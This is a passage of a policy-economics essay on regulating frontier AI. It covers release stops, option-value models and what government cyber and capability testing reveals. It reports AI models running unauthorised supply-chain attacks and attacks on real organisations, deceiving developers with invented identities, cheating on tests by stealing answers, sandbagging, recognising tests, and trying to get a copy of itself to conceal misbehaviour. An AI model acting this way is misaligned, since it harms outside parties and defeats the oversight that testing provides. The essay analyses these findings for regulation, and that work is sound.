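Legislators could make that decision easier by tying the standard of proof to the length of the stop. With the invented figures used earlier for licensing, requiring approval was worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded about 4.3%. Now suppose that a two-month stop on one model costs 4 points if the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, the stop gives the developer time to add safeguards that prevent 300 points of harm. With *p* as the chance that the model is dangerous, the stop is worthwhile when

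300 × *p* > 4 × (1 − *p*),

which is true for any chance above about 1.3%. If the stop lasts so long that it costs 40 points and still prevents only 300, the chance has to exceed about 11.8%.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and testers who cannot rule out a danger have not said whether they think its probability is 1% or 30%. Whatever the exact numbers, a short stop needs much less evidence than a long one, provided that someone uses the time to run better tests or add safeguards. Similarly, in criminal law, the police can arrest a suspect on less evidence than a jury needs to convict, but cannot hold the suspect for long without a charge. A law on frontier models could let officials delay a release for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion, and require them to convince a judge to extend the delay. As reported, none of the five proposals requires more evidence for a longer delay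 than for a shorter one. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require an imminent risk for any stop, even a brief one.

The rule for late reviews could also depend on how easily the developer can undo the release. If officials miss their deadline on a model the company runs on its own servers, letting the release go ahead is a tolerable risk, because the company can still withdraw the model when the results arrive. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would help by requiring developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. The risk is greater for open weights, and a legislature could reasonably make their developers wait for the results even when the government causes the delay. It would then need another way to hurry the testers, such as letting developers ask a court to set a final date.

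## When learning before deciding is worth the delay

A two-month pause is worthwhile only if officials learn something during it that changes what they do. Economists have studied this trade-off between delay and learning since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separately showed that an irreversible step should have to meet a stricter standard than a reversible one.

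Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. The valley is equally likely to turn out ordinary, in which case the dam brings a net gain of 60, or precious, in which case flooding it brings a net loss of 40. The average is a gain of 10, so a government that looks only at that average will build. But suppose ten years of study would show which kind of valley it is, and the delay would reduce the possible gain from 60 to 50. Waiting is then worth 25 on average, because the government will build only if the valley is ordinary. The extra 15 is the option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. Even a government that cares only about average results, and not about avoiding risk, should wait. Henry argued that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible step too often.

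Studying a valley before damming it is worth something only because the government can still refuse to build the dam. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should adopt AI, the venture investor Gaurav Tewari repeats a warning from management research. A decision made in stages is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime and a meaningful decision still to make. A government that can test AI models but has no power over their release lacks a credible right to act later. It may still learn a great deal from the tests, but someone else decides whether the models are released.

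### Harm and regulation can both be irreversible

The prospect of learning more about AI can be a reason for governments to restrict it in the meantime, because some releases are irreversible. It can also be a reason to hold off, because regulation can have effects that nobody can undo. Charles Kolstad examined both kinds of irreversibility in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), in the context of climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before scientists know how bad the warming will be. But a company that builds a cleaner power plant cannot get its money back if the warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait.

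Kolstad also showed that the first argument is weaker than it looks. It holds only if society might later want to take back some of its past emissions. If society could respond to bad news well enough by emitting less from then on, the earlier emissions would not have ruled out any choice it would have wanted to make.

Irreversibility is a much stronger argument for caution with open weights, which developers cannot recall after release, than with a model that its developer can still restrict. But caution can also cause irreversible losses. Firms cannot recover what they spent preparing for the EU's original deadline on high-risk systems, and people can die when a useful medical system is delayed.

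In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that the prospect of better science can justify less precaution now, even if regulation has no irreversible costs, because people who know more later can manage a given danger better. Whether that prospect justifies less precaution or more depends on how much people dislike risk. Under the preferences economists most often assume, it justifies more only if relative risk aversion, a standard measure of that dislike, is below one. Economists commonly use values of one or more. Option value therefore provides no general rule in favour of regulating early or late, because the better choice depends on which effects are irreversible and how people learn.

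### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology simply because time passes. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, some of the industries that switched cannot go back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become. Nobody knows beforehand whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers the estimated chance that it is. If μ is that estimate, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ).

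Industries should then switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage, and the pace should typically increase once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the economists' numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology could not go back. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The estimated chance of disaster falls slowly and is still about 8% after 20 years without one. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

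In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should, counterintuitively, spread more slowly, because faster improvement also makes the permanent damage grow faster, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous gains still to come. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the numbers they assume. They discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, the present value of damage that grows by 2.6% a year is about 71 times its first year's amount, and for damage that grows by 3.8% it is 500 times. With a discount rate of 5%, the figures would be about 42 and 83. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early delay sacrifices almost nothing. That assumption hardly fits systems that hundreds of millions of people already use. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with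 caution.

The economists' argument for regulation is stronger than the dates they give. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early and sometimes in the wrong order across industries. Pervasive disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax that is the same for every industry cannot correct the order, but a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries can. The economists show that, in their model, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation.

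This supports slow adoption, but we can't conclude much from it about testing. In the model, people learn about the danger only by seeing whether a disaster happens each year. The model doesn't include tests that could reveal the danger before anyone is hurt.

### Learning from use

If people can only find out whether a technology is harmful by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) built a two-period model on this assumption. In the first period, a government chooses how widely people may use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of full use the government allowed.

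Suppose that in each period full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, also does harm of 4. Suppose too that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. A government that could not learn anything would allow AI only if it put the chance of harm below 25%. A government that puts the chance at 27% expects to lose 0.08 in the first period. But full use will reveal whether AI is harmful, and the 73% chance that it is harmless and brings a gain of 1 in the second period is worth about 0.66 today. Because this outweighs the expected loss, the government should allow full use at once.

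That answer assumes that the government can withdraw AI if it turns out to be harmful. If it cannot, the same government should begin with about 45% of full use. A more optimistic government, which puts the chance of harm at 20%, should begin with about 69%, although it would allow full use if it did not expect to learn anything. So when a release is irreversible, the chance to learn from use leads a pessimistic government to allow more use at first and an optimistic one to allow less.

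The argument for learning from use weakens quickly as the possible harm grows. With a harm of 4, a government that can withdraw AI should accept up to about a 39% chance of harm for the sake of learning. With a harm of 1,000, it should accept no more than about 0.2%. Gans says his paper is mainly about harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. The argument is reasonable for these harms, but it would be reckless to apply it to a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

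Gans also considers "lab learning", which needs no public use and is the closest thing in his model to government testing. Lab learning never justifies an earlier release. It can justify delaying an irreversible release, but it doesn't change how much use a government should allow at first when a release is reversible. He thinks it works best where the process in the laboratory is the same as the one outside. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software may meet that standard. A test of what a chatbot does to students' motivation probably can't, because teachers and students will change how they work once everyone has the chatbot. Testing access is therefore usually most valuable for the dangers that would be most harmful for a government to learn about from experience.

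Governments can also learn from a limited release. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles analyze a case in which a developer first offers its model to a small group of users. A larger group is more likely to reveal a problem, but it also exposes more people to harm. The best group size therefore rises with the later value of the information and falls with the harm expected during the trial. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

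In the model, developers may also sincerely believe the risks are smaller than other people think, and the regulator cannot see what they believe. A tax on harm will therefore not deter a developer that expects none, and a tax based on a developer's stated beliefs gives it a reason to misstate them. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. Under the best policy in the model, the regulator allows full release when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it requires a trial, after which it approves the AI system or orders its withdrawal.

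In an earlier paper with the same title, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) concluded that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best outcome. The 2026 version centers on disagreement about risk and recommends approval after a trial over liability. The policy conclusion evidently depends on which problem the economists model, and real regulators face all of these problems at once. The 2026 version makes an exception for releases that nobody can reverse. In that case a trial with users has no value, and the regulator should allow only the AI models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. A model with open weights can't be recalled, so any learning has to come from tests before its release.

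### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Real governments learn whether a technology is good or bad both from its scaling and from the passage of time, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society would be, because it cares less about harm to others or captures more than its share of the gains.

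The best policy they find is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For instance, a regulator might allow a million users in the first month and ten million in the second, then hold the cap there if testers found something alarming. The regulator does not need to know what the company knows, because the company remains free to go more slowly. If it does, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and society should welcome the restraint because the company is more willing to take risks than society is.

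Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit gives the best guaranteed result however the company learns and whichever preferences of this kind it has. That resembles maximin, but the worst case here concerns only what the regulator doesn't know about the company. The regulator still weighs the danger itself by its probability. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove, for technologies with a finite number of levels, that the regulator would in some cases later want to abandon any other policy with this guarantee. This matters because a company has a reason to manoeuvre around a promise that officials will be tempted to break.

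A regulator cannot work out the right limit from the proofs, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. They consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models premature, because people had since learned a lot from more powerful systems without significant harm. The version of their paper that makes this argument is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People can disagree about whether the break-in was significant harm, but it shows how soon a judgment based on a lack of reported harm can need revising.

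All these economic models assume that whoever learns about the technology can act on what they learn. Acemoglu and Lensman's government can ban the technology from an industry, Gans's can withdraw it, Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator can refuse approval, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's can hold the cap where it is. None of the models includes a body that can only examine an AI system and make suggestions. The models are good arguments for learning before allowing full release, but they support granting access first only to the extent that powers to act follow.

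### A worked model of access first

A simple calculation can include the possibility that powers do not follow. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real and *H* the harm it would do. A binding rule costs *C*. It prevents a share *e*₀ of the harm if legislators make it now, and a larger share *e*₁ if they make it after tests have shown them what to aim at. Access costs *A*. If the danger is not real, there is a chance *f* that the tests will mislead legislators into making a rule anyway. Finally, *q* is the chance that all four links hold, so that tests reveal the danger, in time, to people who can act and do. The expected losses are:

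- No rule: *pH*
- A rule now: *C* + *p*(1 − *e*₀)*H*
- Access first: *A* + *p*[*H* − *q*(*e*₁*H* − *C*)] + (1 − *p*)*fC*

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. There is a 10% chance of a harm of 100, a rule costs 4, and access costs 0.2. A rule made now prevents 60% of the harm, and one informed by access prevents 80%. If there is no harm, access still has a 10% chance of leading to a mistaken rule. The expected loss is 10 with no rule, 8 with a rule now, and 10.56 − 7.6*q* with access first, where *q* is the chance that access leads to a rule if the harm is real.

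Access first therefore beats having no rule once *q* exceeds the low threshold of about 0.07, but it beats a rule now only if *q* exceeds about 0.34. The losses in each case explain the gap. If the danger is not real, a rule made now wastes 4, while access first wastes 0.6 on average. If the danger is real, the total loss is 44 with a rule made now. With access first, it is about 24 if every link holds and about 100 if any of them breaks.

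If each link has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, *q* is about 0.41, not far above the threshold of 0.34. The expected loss is then 7.4, and access first is the best of the three options. If only the last link is weaker, so that people who receive a timely warning act on it half the time, *q* falls to about 0.26, the loss rises to 8.6, and a rule now is better. A rule now becomes the better choice once the chance of action drops below about 66%.

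If a law lets officials stop a dangerous release on their own findings, and this raises the chance of action from 50% to 95%, the expected loss falls from 8.6 to 6.9. Officials with this power might use it by mistake more often. Doubling the chance of a mistaken rule to 20% would add 0.36 to the expected loss, much less than the reduction of about 1.7, provided that the loss from a mistake is no more than 4.

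The other numbers matter too.

| What changes | No rule | Rule now | Access first | Access first is best if *q* exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 10.56 − 7.6*q* | 0.34 |
| A rule now prevents 40% of the harm, not 60% | 10 | 10 | 10.56 − 7.6*q* | 0.07 |
| Any rule costs 2, not 4 | 10 | 6 | 10.38 − 7.8*q* | 0.56 |
| A rule made later costs 8, not 4 | 10 | 8 | 10.92 − 7.2*q* | 0.41 |
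| The chance of a mistaken rule is 50%, not 10% | 10 | 8 | 12 − 7.6*q* | 0.53 |
| The harm is 1,000, not 100 | 100 | 44 | 100.56 − 79.6*q* | 0.71 |

People who favour waiting for evidence tend to think that early rules are clumsy and expensive. If they are right, the table supports waiting. A rule made now that would prevent only 40% of the harm is no better than no rule, and very little has to go right for access first to be the better choice. A later rule might cost more because companies and users have built around unregulated models, as Collingridge feared, but this raises the threshold only modestly.

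A larger harm strengthens the case for acting now. For the gravest dangers, a mediocre rule that is certain to apply can be better than a good one that may never be adopted. As the harm grows, the burdens of rules and tests become negligible beside it, so the better policy is the one that prevents more of the harm on average. A rule now prevents 60% for certain, while access first prevents 80% with probability *q*. Access first is therefore better only if *q* is above 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If its four links are equally likely to hold, each must hold more than about 93% of the time.

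### Rules that governments can revise

The calculation is biased against early rules in one respect, because it assumes that a government must choose between a rule and access. A government could make a rule now, test models too, and improve the rule when the results arrive. If improving the rule adds no loss, the expected loss is 8.2 − 2*q*, and access without a rule is better only when *q* exceeds about 0.42, instead of 0.34. With four links at 80%, the two policies are almost level at 7.4 each, with the early rule very slightly ahead.

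Being able to repeal the rule makes a bigger difference. Suppose tests clear 90% of harmless models, and legislators then repeal the rule soon enough to avoid half the loss it would cause in those cases. The expected loss falls to about 6.6 − 2*q*, and access without a rule does better only if *q* is above about 0.71. If tests also wrongly clear one dangerous model in ten, leading legislators to repeal a rule that was working, the threshold falls back to about 0.61.

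This depends on governments revising rules readily, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report warned that they might not. If nobody improves or repeals an early rule once it is entrenched, adding access to it wastes 0.2. A legislature that wants the benefit of both the early rule and access should make revision the default, for example by having the rule expire unless legislators renew it after seeing the test results.

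### Harm that comes in steps

The model also treats harm as a single event, but much of the harm from AI comes in steps. Fraud and intimate imagery, for example, spread over months, and each step provides evidence. Suppose that half of the harm arrives first, and that the government then always makes an informed rule that prevents 80% of the rest. The expected loss from having no rule at the start falls from 10 to 6.4. The expected loss is 7 for a rule made now and improved after the first step, and 6.96 − 4*q* for access first. Access first is therefore slightly better than the early rule even if the links never hold, and better than waiting if *q* exceeds 0.14.

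This is the strongest result in favour of patience, but it assumes that the government always responds to the first half of the harm. If the government responds only half the time, waiting leads to a loss of 8.2, compared with 7.5 for an early rule that the government might improve. Access first then needs a *q* of about 0.22 to be the best choice. The result also doesn't support waiting when a danger arrives all at once, as with an engineered pandemic, because most of the harm may come in the first step.

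### Disputed probabilities

Nobody knows whether *p* is 10%, and people arguing about AI policy give very different figures. With four links at 80%, access first is the best of the three original policies when *p* is between about 2% and 12%. Below that range the tests cost more than they save, and above it a rule now is better. The AI experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament fell on both sides of that range, though they were for a different danger, extinction.

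Access first saves the most, about 1.5, when *p* is about 6.7%. At that value, a government that could not run tests would be indifferent between making a rule and making none. Information is most valuable to people who are undecided, because someone who is confident either way expects the tests to change little and so has less reason to pay for them or wait for the results.

Agreeing to access first, however, means a larger expected loss for confident people who are worried than for those who are sceptical. Someone who puts the danger at 1% thinks access first adds about 0.3 to the expected loss compared with having no rule, while someone who puts the danger at 20% thinks it adds about 2.3 compared with a rule now. The sceptic can therefore accept testing as a compromise that loses little, but the worried person has good reason to ask for some power to act on the results from the start.

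## How much government testing reveals about risk

The calculations so far assumed that tests have an 80% chance of revealing a real danger. Nobody has measured the true figure, and it surely varies by danger. The best evidence is on cyberattacks, because testers can build a practice target and see whether a model breaks into it. UK AISI published several such tests in 2026.

### The 32-step network attack

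The Last Ones is a simulated company network that UK AISI built to test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

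UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in only 2 of 10 when UK AISI first reported on it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still outscore the older by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial control systems, so the improvement was probably real. Developers can therefore make a model noticeably more dangerous after officials have tested it, and a law that requires only one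 test would not catch the change.

These results are strong evidence of capability, since no model could finish 32 connected steps by guessing. They may even understate it, because UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

The results are much weaker evidence about harm. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders and was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but companies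 also restrict and monitor how people use their models, which may partly explain why no catastrophe followed.

UK AISI then built a better-defended network called Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. The network had automated protection on its computers and three separate zones, and UK AISI had not planted a route through it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

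Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. Nobody was watching for intruders, and UK AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result is therefore more worrying for an ordinary firm with nobody on watch at night than for a bank with a security team.

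### GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks

A model that can carry out cyberattacks is more dangerous if it does so without permission. In September 2026 UK AISI published simulations in which it asked OpenAI's models to carry out a security test and checked whether they attacked anything outside the test's limits. GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack, tampering with code that other people's programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive the software's developers.

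UK AISI ran these tests before the model's public release, without touching any real systems. It had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the percentages do not measure what an ordinary customer would see. Its first instructions were also somewhat ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets, so the ambiguity cannot explain all of the attacks.

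The main uncertainty is whether the model had detected that its surroundings were fake. If it had, it might have behaved worse than it would in reality, because nobody could get hurt, or better, because someone might be checking. UK AISI said only that it was possible the model would attempt the same thing in reality. It had reason to take that possibility seriously, because agents had already attacked real organisations that summer. UK AISI found those incidents useful for assessing models, but it called spotting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

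### Why test scores can mislead

The evaluation gap between tests and real use can lead officials to overestimate or underestimate risk. Bengio and colleagues write that test performance often seems to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A model that answers chemistry questions at an expert level may still be unable to recover from a simple mistake halfway through a long job.

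Tests can also understate what a model can do. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on a set of short cyber tasks so that it can compare results across years. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so UK AISI could not use the set to measure how far the model's abilities extended beyond those tasks.

A harder problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. A model might then deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it thinks testers are watching. The clues that reveal a test can be hard to remove. In April 2026 UK AISI described placing an AI agent in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform, with measures meant to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, as well as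 one of its human operators.

In July 2026 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published a list of priorities for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The Singapore Consensus describes capabilities and behaviour that undermine human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice", and calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. One approach is to look for signs of concealment inside the model rather than rely on its answers, but this requires much more access than a customer has.

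Cheating also complicates testing. UK AISI defines it as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal, and found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder reports that the rates on UK AISI's cyber tests ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and UK AISI thought the differences depended heavily on how developers had trained the models.

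The problem became acute in June 2026, when METR, a research non-profit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

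| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far below or far above the limit, depending on how the test scored stolen answers. Neither scoring rule is obviously right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can write the software, but if officials are worried about hacking, breaking out of the task to steal the answer is rather close to the skill they want to measure.

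METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This was reasonable given that METR's own measurement had failed, but it made an independent assessment depend partly on the developer's evidence.

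### When tests cannot rule out a danger

Tests of biological risk seldom give as clear a result as a test in which a model takes over a network. Nobody can ask a model to help release a real pathogen, so testers measure knowledge and planning and have to infer whether an attacker would succeed. By December 2025, UK AISI had found that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A high score is worrying, but a novice with good instructions may still ruin the experiment. Laboratory trials with novices can give better evidence of whether an attacker would succeed, but they take much longer.

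This is why Anthropic and other developers could only say in 2025 that they had not ruled out that their models could meaningfully help with biological weapons. Their test results were consistent with both a model that gave dangerous help and one that knew a lot but made little practical difference. Google DeepMind's safety framework tries to deal with this uncertainty by setting "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests, which can prompt a response before a model has clearly become dangerous.

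What counts as ruling out a danger is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues observe that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. If one company considers a danger ruled out when its experts put the chance below 5%, and another requires a chance below 0.1%, they could run the same test, agree on every result and still reach opposite conclusions.

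Further testing can resolve uncertainty about a model's capabilities, as it did for OpenAI's Astra in 2026. In August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI kept testing, and the model built a working attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, and that the safeguards had to cover both criminals using the model and the model acting without authorisation.

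More testing could settle whether Astra was capable of carrying out an attack because it was. One successful attack proves that a model has the capability, but failed attempts don't prove that it lacks it, since a better prompt or a larger budget might have worked. If Astra had been harmless, OpenAI could have kept testing until its doubts were small, but it could not have eliminated them. At some point somebody has to stop testing and decide, and the decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

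A law could make this less arbitrary by stating how much testing is enough. A model that succeeds at an attack 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. Testers would need 59 attempts to reduce the chance of seeing only failures to 5%. This would not be very expensive. The median successful run by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy cost $429, so 59 attempts at that price would cost about $25,000. But repeating the test protects only against bad luck, and doesn't help if the model is deliberately failing or the testers have misunderstood how to get the best out of it.

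### What testers need from a developer

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to months inside a company, and the value of a test depends on which kind the testers have. Testers need enough time. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours. If UK AISI had ended each run after a day, it would have missed at least half of the successes and might have reported a much less capable model. Computing power matters for the same reason. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how difficult a task an agent can solve, and even how fast the field appears to be advancing.

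Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal can hide a dangerous ability that someone could use after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and UK AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. Yet a model that is dangerous without safeguards may be reasonably safe with them, so officials should test the safeguards separately. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. That is about a fortyfold improvement, but a few hours would not deter a determined criminal.

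Testers cannot answer some questions about risk just by querying the model. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from a skilfully deceptive one, which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

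Testers may need the right expertise to recognise how serious a flaw is. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. But its team, which included specialists in both conventional security and AI agents, got past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A team with only one kind of specialist might well have concluded that the flaws were harmless.

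CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the example is stronger evidence for testing in general than for testing before release. Early access still helped because it let the team learn how the system worked before the attack.

Outsiders can learn only what the testers may publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had accepted similar terms in 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be low-risk. METR says that OpenAI reviewed the 2026 report only to protect confidential information and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Some details are kept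 secret for good reason, especially those that would help an attacker, but a law could protect them and still guarantee the testers' right to publish their overall conclusion.

Even when testers have generous access, realistic tests can be dangerous. In July 2026 UK AISI gave agents live internet access during a cyber test so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It named several systems as out of bounds, but according to OpenAI it did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. UK AISI ran the later Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which was safer, but a model may more easily recognise an isolated network as a test.

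### What a clean result is worth

Testing has found serious problems early enough to be useful. UK AISI measured GPT-6 Astra's tendency to attack without permission before the public could use the model, so OpenAI could take the result into account when designing safeguards. Tests that find no problems deserve less confidence. OpenAI warns in an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

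Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Their test flags 80% of dangerous models, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%.

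If the test finds nothing, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

The bad result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 16, while the clean result divides them by a little less than five. A bad result is stronger evidence than a clean one whenever a test misses dangerous models more often than it wrongly flags harmless ones, as long as it misses no more than half of the dangerous ones. Tests of capability usually fit this description, because a model can hide or fail to show an ability it has but can hardly display one it lacks.

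If some models detect the test and perform below their ability, the test might flag only 40% of dangerous models. A model that passes would then still have a 6.6% chance of being dangerous, not much below the officials' initial estimate of 10%. The table shows how much this chance depends on the initial estimate.

| Chance of danger before the test | After a bad result | After a clean result | After a clean result, if the test flags only 40% of dangerous models |
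|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% | 21% |

People who disagreed about a model's risk before a clean test will therefore still disagree after it. Someone who initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1% can reasonably call it safe, while someone who started at 30% will still see a risk that would be intolerable in an aircraft. A finding that testers cannot rule out danger may narrow the disagreement even less. If dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to produce that finding, it should not change anyone's estimate. If dangerous models are twice as likely to produce it, an estimate of 10% should rise only to 18%.

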